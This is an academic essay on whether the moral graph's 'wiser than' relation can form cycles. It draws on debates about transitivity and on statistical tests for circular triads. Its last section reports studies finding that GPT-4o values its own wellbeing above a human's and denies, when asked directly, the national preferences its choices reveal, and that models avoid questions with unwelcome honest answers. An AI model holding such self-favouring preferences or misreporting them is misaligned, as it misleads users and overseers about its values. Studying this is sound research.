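The Essentially Comparative View doesn't make cycles inevitable either. On this view, how good an option is depends on which alternatives we are considering. When we consider A, B and C together, each may have a definite degree of goodness, and those degrees form an order. A cycle appears only when we combine judgments made about three separate pairs. A moral graph combines judgments in this way, since each transition story covers only two cards.

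Transitivity can also fail without a cycle. Nebel gives an example based on Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, the subject of Temkin's 1987 article. Many people judge a population A of excellent lives to be better than a much larger population Z of mediocre lives. They also judge Z to be better than A+, a population the same size as Z whose lives are unequal and worse on average. If "better than" is transitive, A is better than A+. But A+ is A with some extra people whose addition is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so some philosophers say neither A nor A+ is better than the other.

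In a graph, these judgments would form a chain of two arrows, A+ → Z → A, with no arrow between its ends. So a graph can have no cycles even if betterness is intransitive. Someone who accepts these judgments would also avoid money pumps, in which a person pays for each step around a circle and ends up where they started.

### Whether the meaning of the words settles it

John Broome, the best-known defender of transitivity, thinks that "better than" is transitive because of its meaning, as comparatives in general are. If someone reported that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Clare, and Clare is taller than Ann, we would conclude that the person had measured badly or did not understand the word "taller". If Broome is right, no example could refute transitivity, because at least one judgment in any cycle must be false.

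Temkin allows that people can use the words in this way, but he thinks another use matters more for deciding what to do. In that use, A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable, given everything relevant to that comparison. Whether "better than" in this sense is transitive depends on what the reasons are, so we can't settle it by definition.

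This seems right as a reply to an argument from meaning alone, but it creates a problem for the spectrum argument, which relies on people's ordinary judgments about what is better. If "better" has a special meaning in that argument, then, as Nebel says, those who use the argument to reject transitivity need to explain that meaning before we accept their premises.

### How sharp the break has to be

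Some critics reject the argument without rejecting transitivity. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve, in *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox* (2003), compare it to Zeno's paradox, in which infinitely many ever smaller steps seem to prevent Achilles from catching the tortoise. Suppose agony has an intensity of 100, and successive steps reduce it by 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, halving each time. Every step is small, but the intensity never falls below 80, so the series never reaches a mild pain. The small steps and the large gap between agony and mild pain are then compatible with transitivity.

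*Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, a reply to Binmore and Voorhoeve, accepts that they have found a flaw in Rachels's argument. Setting the size of a slight step in advance can repair the flaw, because a limited number of steps must then reach the bottom. Theron Pummer states the argument in this form, with barely perceptible steps.

In 2007, Voorhoeve proposed instead that heuristics and biases explain the judgments in such cases. An obvious candidate is Tversky's rule of ignoring small differences on one dimension, which made students' choices between gambles go in a circle. If people compare pains in the same way, their answers may reflect a mental shortcut rather than how bad the pains are. But this may not explain the answers of all Temkin's respondents. Someone who refuses a slightly milder pain that lasts five times as long may have noticed the difference in intensity and thought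 the extra time mattered more.

Pummer's objection does not depend on any psychological explanation. He starts with what follows if transitivity holds. If no number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture, the first premise must fail somewhere in the series. At that point, people can barely tell two neighboring pains apart, yet no amount of extra time makes the milder one worse. Either extra time stops mattering much once a pain is long enough, or a barely noticeable difference in intensity outweighs any length of time. Pummer finds both implausible and calls this kind of sharp break hypersensitivity.

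Pummer argues that giving up transitivity does not avoid the break, and his argument does not use transitivity. He compares each pain in the series with the same two years of torture and asks whether some duration of that pain would be worse. The answer is yes for torture, since three years are worse than two, and no for the hangnail, so it must change somewhere in between. At that point, enough years of one pain would be worse than two years of torture, but no number of years of a barely milder pain would be.

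Rejecting transitivity therefore does not remove the sharp break, unless extra time can make up for a slight difference when we compare two neighbouring pains with each other but not when we compare each with the torture. Someone who accepts the Essentially Comparative View could say this, but Pummer thinks it so implausible that the spectrum argument gives us at most a weak reason to reject transitivity. This reply is strong because it removes the main benefit of accepting cycles.

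### What happens to good and bad

Nebel objects that cycles would undermine both our comparisons and our judgments that some things are good and others bad. He connects the two with a pair of principles. If something is good, anything better than it is also good, and if something is bad, anything worse than it is also bad.

To show the conflict, Nebel combines pleasure and pain in one series. The first member, A, contains one year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain becomes slightly less intense but lasts twice as long. The last member, Z, contains three years of ecstasy and about 33.6 million years of mild pain.

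Each step seems to make things worse, since the pleasure becomes much shorter and the pain much longer. But people who think that no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony, and no amount of mild pleasure as good as ecstasy, should call A bad and Z good. If A is bad and each member is worse than the one before, then Z must be bad too. Anyone who accepts the cycle must say either that something good can be worse than something bad, or that nothing in the series is good or bad. Nebel considers both absurd and rejects the spectrum argument instead.

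Temkin would give up the link between the two kinds of judgment, at least for words that depend on several dimensions, such as "hairy". In his example, each head in a series has many more hairs than the one before it, but they are spread slightly less evenly. Each head seems hairier than the one before, yet the final head has a bald spot six inches wide and is not hairy. Nebel replies that if the number of hairs helps decide which head is hairier, it should also help decide whether a head is hairy. He finds it hard to believe that a barely visible change in how the hair is spread could stop a head from being hairy while the extra hair still made it hairier than before.

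Nebel admits that he has no decisive argument for his principles. He supports them partly by appealing to what we have reason to want. If we have strong reasons to want one outcome and even stronger reasons to want another, it is hard to see how we could lack strong reasons to want the second. Temkin himself explains "better" in terms of reasons, so this argument carries weight against his view too.

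### Parity and vagueness

Many philosophers keep transitivity by denying that every small step makes things worse. One way to do this relies on parity, an idea Ruth Chang has defended. Two options are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

The parenting cards on curiosity and a healthy family environment can illustrate parity. Raters judged neither card better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved curiosity card would be wiser than the family card. If raters still judge neither wiser after the improvement, the original cards were not equal and may be on a par.

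Raters judged curiosity to be wiser than discipline. Suppose, hypothetically, that they also see discipline and family environment as on a par. Discipline is then not worse than family environment, and family environment is not worse than curiosity, but discipline is worse than curiosity. So "not worse than" is not transitive here, though "wiser than" still is, because the only arrow runs from discipline to curiosity. A developer who read missing arrows as ties would wrongly conclude that all three cards were equally wise.

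Nebel cites Parfit, Toby Handfield and Chang as applying this idea to the spectrum. They hold that some members of the series are neither better nor worse than the ones before them. If they are right, the chain of "worse than" judgments breaks at those points and does not form a cycle. People may think there is a cycle because it is easy to mistake "not better" for "worse".

Nebel doubts that parity is enough for his combined series. He argues that a bad thing must be worse than any comparable thing that is not bad. Suppose A is bad and B is on a par with it. If B were not bad, it would be better than A, so B must be bad too. Repeating the argument for each step makes Z bad, although it seemed good. A defender of parity could reply that a slightly bad outcome and a neutral one may be on a par if they are very different in kind. The series could then go from bad to not bad without either outcome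 being better than the other. This claim is less radical than denying that whatever is better than a good thing is also good.

Nebel tentatively prefers an explanation based on vagueness. One more dollar never seems enough to make a person rich, but if it never were, a billionaire wouldn't be rich either. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox. The claim that each member of Nebel's series is bad if the one before it is could likewise seem true at every step but be false at some. On one theory of vagueness, there is a first step where the claim is false, but nobody can know which.

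Spectrum arguments have a different logical form from sorites arguments, but Thomas (2021) argues in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* that at least some of them still arise from vagueness, and that vagueness may often be the most natural explanation. If so, the fact that every step in a cycle looks right is weak evidence that every step is right.

Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest a relation that falls between parity and betterness, which they call "almost better". They think some steps in a spectrum are only almost better than the step before. Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive and can form cycles. They compare the spectrum to a strengthened version of Condorcet's paradox.

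Each reasonable way of weighing the considerations can be treated as a voter. Suppose there are 26 ways of weighing intensity against duration, each of which ranks the experiences from A to Z in a consistent order but starts from a different point in the circle. Then 25 of the 26 weightings, or 96% (own arithmetic), support each comparison in the cycle, including the one from Z back to A. Someone looking at any one comparison would feel almost certain of it, although no single weighting supports them all. This explains why the small steps are appealing without making betterness itself run in a circle.

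### Two readings of "wiser"

Temkin and his critics write about pains, lives and populations, not values cards, so applying their arguments to the moral graph is an analysis of its definition of "wiser", not a report of their views. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as wiser than an old one if it makes the old one unnecessary, by clarifying it or by balancing it adequately with other important values. Whether this relation is transitive depends on how much of the old value the new one has to keep.

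On a strict reading, value B is wiser than value A if B keeps everything that matters in A and adds something. If C is wiser than B in the same sense, C also keeps everything that matters in A and adds something, so C is wiser than A. A cycle is impossible because the set of things that matter grows with every arrow and can never return to its original size.

The strict reading does not fit the example Klingefjord and colleagues use to explain their procedure. The "Inspiring Discipline" card lists a sense of achievement among its criteria. The "Igniting Curiosity" card lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. The story connecting the two cards mentions achievement, but the curiosity card does not. Someone who later compares curiosity with a third value sees the curiosity card and a new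 story, not the earlier one.

GPT-4 named achievement and personal growth as what discipline and curiosity were both really about. It might name delight for curiosity and a hypothetical third card, "Enjoying the Moment". A rater could reasonably agree that someone who moved from curiosity to enjoyment better understood what curiosity gave them. But enjoyment need not lead to achievement, so a person who had moved from discipline to curiosity for the sake of achievement would have lost what they were looking for.

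Clarification is transitive only if what is really important about each value stays the same across comparisons. In the trial, GPT-4 determines this separately for each pair. Even if each value has a fixed core, the method resembles Temkin's Essentially Comparative View, because the consideration that settles a comparison depends on which two cards are being compared.

On a loose reading, the new value only has to balance the old concern adequately with others, and it may give that concern less weight than before. Suppose raters accept a move as long as the new value keeps three quarters of the weight the old one gave to its main concern. The share of the original weight left is 75% after one step, 56% after two, 42% after three, 32% after four and 24% after five (own arithmetic). Raters would accept each step but reject a direct move from the first value to the last.

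The religious branch of the trial's graph, where "Faith-anchored personal growth" was judged wiser than "Religious Adherence", shows how this could happen. Two hypothetical cards could extend the chain: "Growth through Conscience", which treats faith as one of several sources of guidance, and "Growth through Reflection", which does not mention faith. A believer might accept each step as a better balance and still deny that reflection can replace scripture.

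So far this is only an intransitive chain. It becomes a cycle if a story about the return journey also persuades people. It is easy to imagine one in which the narrator, after years of reflecting alone, realises they were looking for guidance from something greater than themselves and returns to scripture.

The loose reading can even produce a cycle of two values. Suppose one card gives 55% of its weight to candour and 45% to care, and another reverses those weights. Moving from the first card to the second keeps 82% of candour's weight and adds to care's (own arithmetic). Moving back does the same with candour and care swapped. If keeping three quarters of a value's weight is enough, both moves count as gains in wisdom, and the definition doesn't give the arrow a direction.

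A fixed standard for "adequately", such as one correct balance of candour and care for each context, would prevent cycles, because the wiser value would then be the one closer to that balance. But the graph's designers follow Taylor in doing without a final standard, so on the loose reading they can't guarantee there will be no cycles.

### When arrows rest on different reasons

Even if clarifying and balancing were each transitive, a graph that mixes them might not be. "Older than" and "taller than" are both transitive, but "older or taller than" is not. If Ann is older than Bob and Bob is taller than Ann, each is older or taller than the other. In the same way, B may be wiser than A because it clarifies A, and C wiser than B because it balances B with another concern, while C neither clarifies nor balances A. The definition's list of reasons also begins with "e.g.", so other kinds of gain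 may count too.

Klingefjord and colleagues could reduce this problem by recording the reason for each arrow and building separate graphs for clarification and balance. A cycle that appeared only when the two graphs were combined would come from mixing two relations and would not show that either was intransitive. The raters' answers do not show which reason applies, because raters say only whether the person in the story became wiser.

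The question about the person also matters because someone can become wiser at every step and still end up with the value they started from. The woman in the invented example about a friend's job returns to Plain Speaking, but she has learned what listening and helping can and cannot do. Raters who say yes to all three stories may be right about her each time. Their answers conflict only when the graph turns them into claims about the values.

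This limits how far Broome's argument applies here. If "wiser" is transitive by its meaning, the woman cannot become wiser three times and end up no wiser than she was at the start. She hasn't done that, so a story about her whole journey could be true without violating transitivity. But the arrows between the cards express the graph's own definition, that a person who has one value no longer needs another. The grammar of "wiser" does not guarantee that this relation is transitive.

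The designers could avoid the ambiguity by asking raters whether the new card alone would be enough to guide someone who had never lived by the old one. If the woman's wisdom comes partly from remembering what she left behind, raters should say no, and some arrows in the cycle would disappear. This question would also better match how a language model would use the graph, since a model trained on the winning card would not have gone through the earlier values.

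### Whether a cycle has to be an error

If Broome is right and "wiser than" means having more wisdom, every cycle of values contains at least one false arrow, however many raters voted for it. If parity explains the spectrum, at least one arrow in the cycle should have been missing. If vagueness explains it, at least one arrow is wrong, although it may be impossible to say which. On the view that Temkin used to hold, and still considers possible, every arrow in a cycle can be correct, and the mistake would be to assume that the arrows form a single order from less wise to wiser.

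For some purposes it may not matter who is right. According to Oscar Horta's *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology*, there are several ways to decide which option in a spectrum is best overall, whether or not "better than" is transitive. A developer who wants only a winning value could therefore choose one without settling the dispute. But someone who uses a moral graph to learn which values people consider wiser has to know whether a cycle reflects a real feature of "wiser than" or an error.

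Nebel's principles suggest a test that the trial's data might already allow, because participants also picked the cards they thought were wise. If a value is wise, a value wiser than it should also be wise. Suppose a cycle contains one card that most participants picked and another that most rejected. Somewhere in the cycle, an arrow must run from a card that most participants considered wise to one that most did not, and by Nebel's principle that arrow is wrong. Researchers could run the same check on every arrow in the graph, whether or not it is part of a cycle.

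The test has limits. Participants picked cards for a whole scenario, while each arrow belongs to a narrower context, and that difference could explain a mismatch. Someone could also agree with Temkin about hairiness and reject the principle. The test cannot detect a false arrow in a cycle whose cards all seem wise to most people. In that case, though, people would accept any of the cards as a guide, so the choice between Temkin's explanation and Broome's matters less to a developer.

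## How many cycles chance alone would leave

The five explanations differ first on whether the 2023 graph could have shown cycles at all. A cycle can only appear where arrows join values into a closed loop, and a graph with few arrows has few loops, so one small cycle among 100 arrows may not be a low count. To judge it, we need the coin-flip baseline, which is the number of cycles we would expect if a coin toss decided each arrow's direction.

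### When raters compare every pair

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out this baseline in 1940 for studies in which a judge compares every pair of items. They counted circular triads, which are sets of three items whose arrows run in a circle. Three arrows can point in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and 2 of these run in a circle, so if coin tosses decide each arrow's direction, a quarter of all triads are circular on average.

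When every pair has been compared, counting circular triads is enough to detect any cycle, because every directed cycle then contains a circular triad (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026, *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*). In the cycle A → B → C → D → A, for example, raters have also compared A and C. If the arrow runs from C to A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If it runs from A to C, then A, C and D do. Longer cycles can be split in the same way.

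There is a shortcut for the count. In every triad that is not circular, exactly one value beats both of the others. So for each value, we count the pairs of values that it beats, add these up, and subtract the sum from the total number of triads. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, write this as

T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2),

where T is the number of circular triads, n the number of values, and sᵢ the number of values that value i beats.

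Seven values form 35 triads, and coin tosses would make 8.75 of them circular on average. If the seven values are in a perfect order, they beat 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 others. That gives 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 35 non-circular triads, so none are circular. The number of circular triads is highest when every value beats exactly three others. Then 7 × 3 = 21 triads are not circular and 14 are. In an invented example between these extremes, the values beat 6, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 others, so 15 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 31 triads are not circular and 4 are.

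Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count, T, into a coefficient of consistence, ζ = 1 − T/Tmax, where the maximum Tmax is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for the most circular arrangement. The invented example scores 1 − 4/14, or 0.71. A coin-tosser scores 1 − 8.75/14, or 0.375, on average, so with seven values a coefficient well above zero does not by itself show judgment. The coin-tosser's average falls towards zero as the number of values grows.

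If coin tosses decided every comparison, seven values would fall in a perfect order only 0.24% of the time and have three or fewer circular triads about 3.3% of the time (own arithmetic). A graph of seven values with at most three circular triads would therefore be significant at the usual 5% level. With five values, even a perfect order is weak evidence against chance, because coin tosses produce one 12% of the time. R Documentation's *circular*, the manual page for a program that runs this test, warns that the standard approximation may be wrong for fewer than eight values, but the program can simulate the coin tosses instead.

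If raters had compared all 3,570 pairs of cards in the trial, random choices would have produced about 24,700 circular triads. Finding only one cycle would then have been overwhelming evidence of order. But 15 votes on every pair would have taken 53,550 judgments, about 36 times as many as the trial collected.

### A graph with 100 arrows

The trial graph had some room for cycles. If direction is ignored, 84 arrows can join 85 cards without forming a loop, and every further arrow must close at least one. So if the 100 arrows join 100 different pairs, the graph contains at least 16 loops, any of which could have been a cycle. But a long loop is unlikely to be a cycle by chance. The arrows in a loop of four values can point in 16 ways, and only 2 of those ways form a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 8. For a loop of ten values, it is 1 in 512.

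Suppose the 100 compared pairs were placed at random among the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 cards. The chance that three particular pairs are all among them is 100/3,570 × 99/3,569 × 98/3,568, or about 0.0000213. The 85 cards form 98,770 triads, so we expect 98,770 × 0.0000213, or about 2.1, to have all three pairs compared. If a coin toss decided each comparison, a quarter of these triads would be cycles, or about 0.5.

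The same steps work for loops of four values. There are 2,024,785 ways to choose four values, and each set can form 3 different loops, for 6,074,355 possible loops. The chance that all four pairs in a given loop are among the 100 is about 0.00000058, so we expect about 3.5 loops and 0.4 cycles. The table continues the calculation (own arithmetic).

| Values in the loop | Expected loops | Chance that a loop is a cycle | Expected cycles |
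|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1/8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 1/16 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 10.9 | 1/32 | 0.3 |

On these assumptions, coin tosses would leave about one cycle of three or four values. Klingefjord and colleagues found one cycle, which they called small, so their result is about what chance would produce.

Counting longer cycles makes the result look slightly better. The expected number of cycles of all lengths is about 3.6. If cycles occurred independently, coin tossing would leave at most one about one time in eight. The true chance is probably higher, because cycles share arrows and tend to come in bunches. The result is still compatible with coin tossing when cycles of every length are counted.

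### Clusters and contexts

This baseline assumes that the compared pairs were scattered at random, but clustering packed them together, which closes many more triads. In the earlier hypothetical case of 17 clusters of 5 cards, all 100 arrows would fall among 170 pairs, and each cluster would contain 10 triads. The chance that a triad is closed would be 100/170 × 99/169 × 98/168, or about 20%. We would expect 34 closed triads and, with coin tosses, about 8.5 circular ones (own arithmetic). Finding only one cycle would then be good evidence against coin tossing.

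Contexts, by contrast, reduce the number of cycles expected by chance. If only 1 in 36 three-arrow cycles remained after accounting for contexts, as in the earlier case of six equal contexts, the expected number of circular triads in the scattered graph would fall from 0.5 to about 0.015, so a single cycle would be more than expected by chance.

These assumptions put the baseline anywhere from almost zero to more than eight, so one observed cycle could be surprisingly high, about as expected, or surprisingly low. The only reliable baseline comes from the pairs that raters compared. A researcher would keep every compared pair and its context, toss a coin for the direction of each arrow, count the cycles, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The real count would be evidence of order if it were lower than the count in at least 95% of the shuffled graphs. If the institute's software blocked arrows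 that would close a loop, the shuffled graphs would have to follow the same rule.

The calculation is simple, but without the missing export of the graph's data, the baseline for the trial graph is unknown.

The export would also have to include the stories that raters rejected. In the published accounts, a story either becomes an arrow in the direction GPT-4 wrote it or is dropped, and neither account describes reversing an arrow when most raters saw a loss. If no arrows were reversed, raters could only remove arrows from the set GPT-4 proposed, which cannot create a cycle. Researchers should therefore first count the cycles among the proposed stories. The raters would deserve credit for the order if there were many cycles and the votes removed nearly all of them, but not if there was only one to begin with.

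### How many closed triads a test needs

A direct test could look only at closed triads. If coin tosses decide the direction of each edge and we treat triads as independent, the chance of no cycle in k closed triads is 0.75ᵏ. This is 5.6% for 10 triads and 4.2% for 11, so we need at least 11 closed triads without a cycle to reject coin tossing at the 5% level. If one triad is circular we need 18, and if two are, 23 (own arithmetic). A random graph of the trial's size has about 2 closed triads.

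Triads that share arrows are not fully independent, which weakens the test. When raters compare every pair among six values, the values form 20 triads. The formula gives a 0.3% chance that none is circular, but the exact figure is 2.2%. The minimum of 11 is therefore reliable only for triads that share no arrows. Testing 11 separate triads takes 33 arrows, or 495 votes at 15 votes each, a third of what the trial collected. Comparing every pair among seven values takes only 21 arrows and 315 votes, and it would test for order better than a graph of 100 scattered arrows.

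However, even a crowd whose choices follow quite a weak order can produce fewer cycles than coin tossing would. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a model in which the items have a true order and the better one wins each comparison with a fixed probability p. The expected share of circular triads is then p(1 − p), which is 25% for coin tosses, 16% if the better item wins 80% of the time, and 9% if it wins 90% of the time. We should therefore expect a few circular triads from a real order with some error in it.

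A weaker order takes more triads to detect. Researchers need about 36 independent triads for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 9% share of cyclic triads from the 25% expected by chance. For a 16% share they need about 130 (own arithmetic), which would take 390 separate arrows and almost four times as many votes as the 2023 trial collected.

Researchers can estimate the share of circular triads without comparing every pair. Pokharel and colleagues show that if pairs are chosen at random, the share among closed triads is an unbiased estimate of the share in the complete set. They developed the method for language models that rank people for scarce help, such as housing for homeless people or emergency care. But the estimate is valid only if the choice of pairs is unrelated to the outcomes. The trial doesn't meet this condition, because GPT-4 picked pairs that looked like upgrades and the institute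 discarded pairs on which raters disagreed.

### What biologists do with missing pairs

Biologists who study dominance in animal groups also lack data on some pairs, because some animals never interact with each other. They have often used indices such as Kendall's to measure how closely a group fits a linear order. *Dominance relationships in a family pack of captive arctic wolves* explains that these indices fall when pairs do not interact, so a low score may reflect missing pairs rather than cycles.

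*A social network perspective on measurements of dominance hierarchies* (Shizuka and McDonald, 2012) proposed a measure called triangle transitivity, which considers only sets of three animals that have all interacted with each other. If a coin toss decided the winner of each pair, 75% of these triads would be transitive on average. The measure subtracts 0.75 from the share of triads that are transitive and multiplies the result by 4, so that coin tossing scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. Missing pairs don't lower the score, so a moral graph would not be penalized for the 97% of pairs that have no arrow.

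The measure can be misleadingly high for a group with little data, though. *The socio-matrix reloaded*, a study of wild lemurs, found its highest score in the group with the fewest known relationships and notes that high scores are more likely in such groups. The study also reports that ten of the twelve groups of six animals in Shizuka and McDonald's data had a perfect score. This would be strong evidence of order if every pair of animals in those groups had interacted, because coin tosses would then produce a perfect score in only 2.2% of groups. In a graph with only two closed triads, coin tosses would produce a perfect score 56% of the time (own arithmetic).

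Biologists therefore compare the score with scores from random networks. *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies* uses 1,000 such networks, each with the same mix of missing, tied and one-way pairs as the real group. Shuffling the directions of the arrows in a moral graph would be a stricter comparison, because it would also keep the same pairs of values connected.

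A second tool, the triad census, also counts sets of three in which a pair has no recorded relation. McDonald and Shizuka (2012) applied it to 40 published datasets on animals from ants to elephants. According to *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors*, cycles were very rare in nearly all groups, and so were "pass-along" triads, in which A dominates B and B dominates C but A and C have no relation. So when A dominates B and B dominates C, A and C usually have a relation too.

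By contrast, if a moral graph of the trial's size had its 100 arrows placed at random, it would contain about 115 chains of two arrows, and raters would have compared the two ends in only about 3 of them (own arithmetic). The other chains would provide no evidence about transitivity. According to the lemur study, a missing pair can mean either that two animals have no clear relationship or that nobody observed them. Missing arrows in a moral graph are just as ambiguous, so a triad census would be informative only if researchers recorded why each one was missing.

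### Splitting the votes into a ranking and a circulation

Counting triads also discards the size of each majority. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, complained that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified using triads as the unit only by simplicity and convenience. Using triads does little harm when every pair has been compared, but in a sparse graph a loop of four or more values may contain no closed triad.

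HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye introduced in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), deals with both problems. It gives every value a score so that the differences between scores match the votes with the smallest sum of squared errors. The part of the votes that the scores cannot explain is called circulation, and it forms cycles.

The invented votes from the discussion of filters show how HodgeRank works. Of 15 raters, 13 saw a gain in the move from A to B and 1 saw a loss, so the net vote is 12/15, or 0.80. For B to C the votes were 12 and 1, a net 0.73, and for C to A they were 9 and 5, a net 0.27. If a ranking explained everything, the net votes around the cycle would add up to zero, because the cycle ends at the score where it started. Here they add up to 1.80. HodgeRank spreads this evenly, so each arrow carries a circulation of 0.60, leaving 0.20 from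 A to B, 0.13 from B to C, and −0.33 from C to A. The scores are then 0 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.33 for C.

| Move | Net vote | Part that fits a ranking | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B → C | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| C → A | 0.27 | −0.33 | 0.60 |

C ranks first, but the ranking explains only about 14% of the votes by sum of squares, and the other 86% is circulation (own arithmetic). If a filter removes the contested arrow from C to A, scores can match the two remaining arrows exactly, so the circulation drops to zero. Researchers should therefore run HodgeRank on all the votes before filtering.

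The method also separates two kinds of circulation. The curl runs around closed triads, and the harmonic part runs around longer loops that closed triads do not account for. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* gives an example that is consistent on every triangle but still circulates around a loop of six. This cannot happen when every pair has been compared. In a graph like the trial's, with at least 16 loops but perhaps only a couple of closed triads, most of any circulation could be harmonic, and a test of triangle transitivity would not detect it.

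### What strong agreement adds

A defender of the shared order can reply that the raters were clearly not choosing at random. Klingefjord and colleagues say participants "overwhelmingly converge" on the direction of the arrows, and the Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only 2 of 71 candidates for disagreement. If raters had picked directions at random, at least 12 of 15 votes would have agreed only 3.5% of the time. Dropping every candidate with more than a fifth of votes opposed would then have left about 2 or 3 of the 71, instead of 69 (own arithmetic).

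This reply is correct about single votes, but the coin in the baseline decides the direction of an arrow, not each rater's vote. Suppose GPT-4 had tossed a coin to choose the direction of each story, and every rater had found every story convincing. The raters would agree unanimously, and the graph would have as many cycles as the baseline predicts. Raters who all count considerations, as in the example of X, Y and Z, would also agree unanimously, and their three arrows would form a cycle.

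Under the two-thirds limit, strong agreement rules out cycles of three values if raters are consistent and the same population judges every arrow, which was not the case in the trial. Even where the limit holds, the lack of short cycles follows from the agreement, so it is not separate evidence of agreement.

A consistent order in one graph may not reappear in the next. Pokharel and colleagues illustrate this with a method that picks a random ranking on each run and answers every comparison from it. Its coefficient of consistence is always 1, but the rankings from two runs agree no more than chance would predict. Among the language models they tested, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen gave the most similar rankings across runs.

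To check whether the order depends on the raters or the stories, the institute could divide its raters at random into two groups and have both judge the same closed triads, using separately written stories. If both graphs had few circular triads and the same order, that would show that the order doesn't depend on which raters took part or how one story was written. If the orders differed, even with few circular triads in each graph, raters would be following the stories in front of them.

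## Whether a consistent order is an order of wisdom

If researchers filled in the missing comparisons and still found almost no cycles, the arrows would follow some order, because such a graph could not arise by chance. The researchers would still have to find out what the cards are ordered by.

### Any single scale gives a graph without cycles

Raters who always call the longer card wiser would never produce a cycle, because if B is longer than A and C is longer than B, then C is longer than A. Their majority votes wouldn't produce one either, since they all give the same answers. The same is true for any quality that gives each card one fixed score, such as how polished, familiar or moderate it is. It is also true for mixtures, because a rater who counts polish twice and familiarity once still ends up with one number for each card.

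If coin tosses set the arrow between every pair of seven cards, the arrows would almost always form a cycle, so finding no cycles excludes nearly every pattern of arrows. But the cards can be ranked in 5,040 ways (own arithmetic), and none of those rankings contains a cycle, whether it orders the cards by wisdom, by length, or by the reverse of either.

A rater can produce a perfectly consistent order without reading the cards. Suppose raters choose the wiser of two cards from a set numbered 1 to 7, and always see the lower number first. Someone who always picks the first card ranks them from 1 to 7 without a cycle. Swapping the cards in every pair reverses that person's ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* reports something similar for Grok, one of five language models asked which of two moral violations was worse. The researchers repeated every set of comparisons with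 the two options swapped. In one set, Grok's answers fitted a complete ranking of seven moral principles both times, but the swap almost reversed the ranking. Violations of physical care went from worst to second-least wrong.

Simple cues may produce orders with fewer cycles than wisdom does, because they are easier to judge. Suppose a rater who judges by length makes mistakes in 2% of comparisons, and a rater who judges by wisdom makes them in 15%. The chance that ten separate closed triads contain no cycle is 82% for the first rater and 26% for the second (own arithmetic). A result with no cycles would then be about three times as likely if the rater judged by length.

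Cycles become likely when several qualities compete. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) illustrates this with language models' results in different subjects of a knowledge test. Measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output each rank the models without a cycle, but cycles were widespread when three measures at a time voted on every pair of models. The criterion was generous, since a subject counted as cyclic if any choice of three measures produced even one cycle. Still, if wisdom means weighing several concerns, a graph without cycles might be a sign that raters were looking at only one.

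### What consistency and agreement add

A defender of the shared order can reply that the raters could have failed the test of consistency. If wisdom is a single scale, raters who perceive it accurately must produce an order, so many cycles would count against the view. A consistent order therefore raises the odds that the raters were judging wisdom rather than answering carelessly. But it does not change the odds that they were judging wisdom rather than length if both would produce an equally clean order.

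Agreement between opposed groups can make it less likely that the order tracks certain qualities other than wisdom. For example, votes in the 2023 trial were rarely split, which is evidence against party loyalty, at least where members of both parties judged the same stories.

However, Republicans and Democrats can see equally well which card is longer or better written, so their agreement doesn't rule out that those qualities explain their choices. Using agreement as a test may even favour moderate cards. People on both sides may rank a moderate card above their own side's card because they think a balanced statement sounds wiser than a strong one. That would produce the same pattern as the institute's examples of a Republican and a Democrat who both preferred the same third value.

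Agreement is also weaker evidence when the people who agree share a source, and the raters in the trial all read stories by GPT-4. Similarly, language models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. The models' agreement alone would not show that each had discovered which outcomes are best.

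### Consistent preferences in language models

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a language model's choices fit a single scale of value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and averaged the answers. Then they checked randomly drawn sets of three outcomes for cycles. Cycles became rarer as models scored higher on a standard knowledge test, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the sets were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

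People would not call the scales behind these choices wise. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices to work out how many lives in one country it would trade for a life in another. They found that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They write that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

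Newer models show the same combination. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and had them carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles. They also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions were rated 310 Elo points lower, so models would choose one only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar question at the reference level (own arithmetic). A model that consistently ranks comfortable questions above uncomfortable ones has a clear order of preferences, but we would hardly call that order wise.

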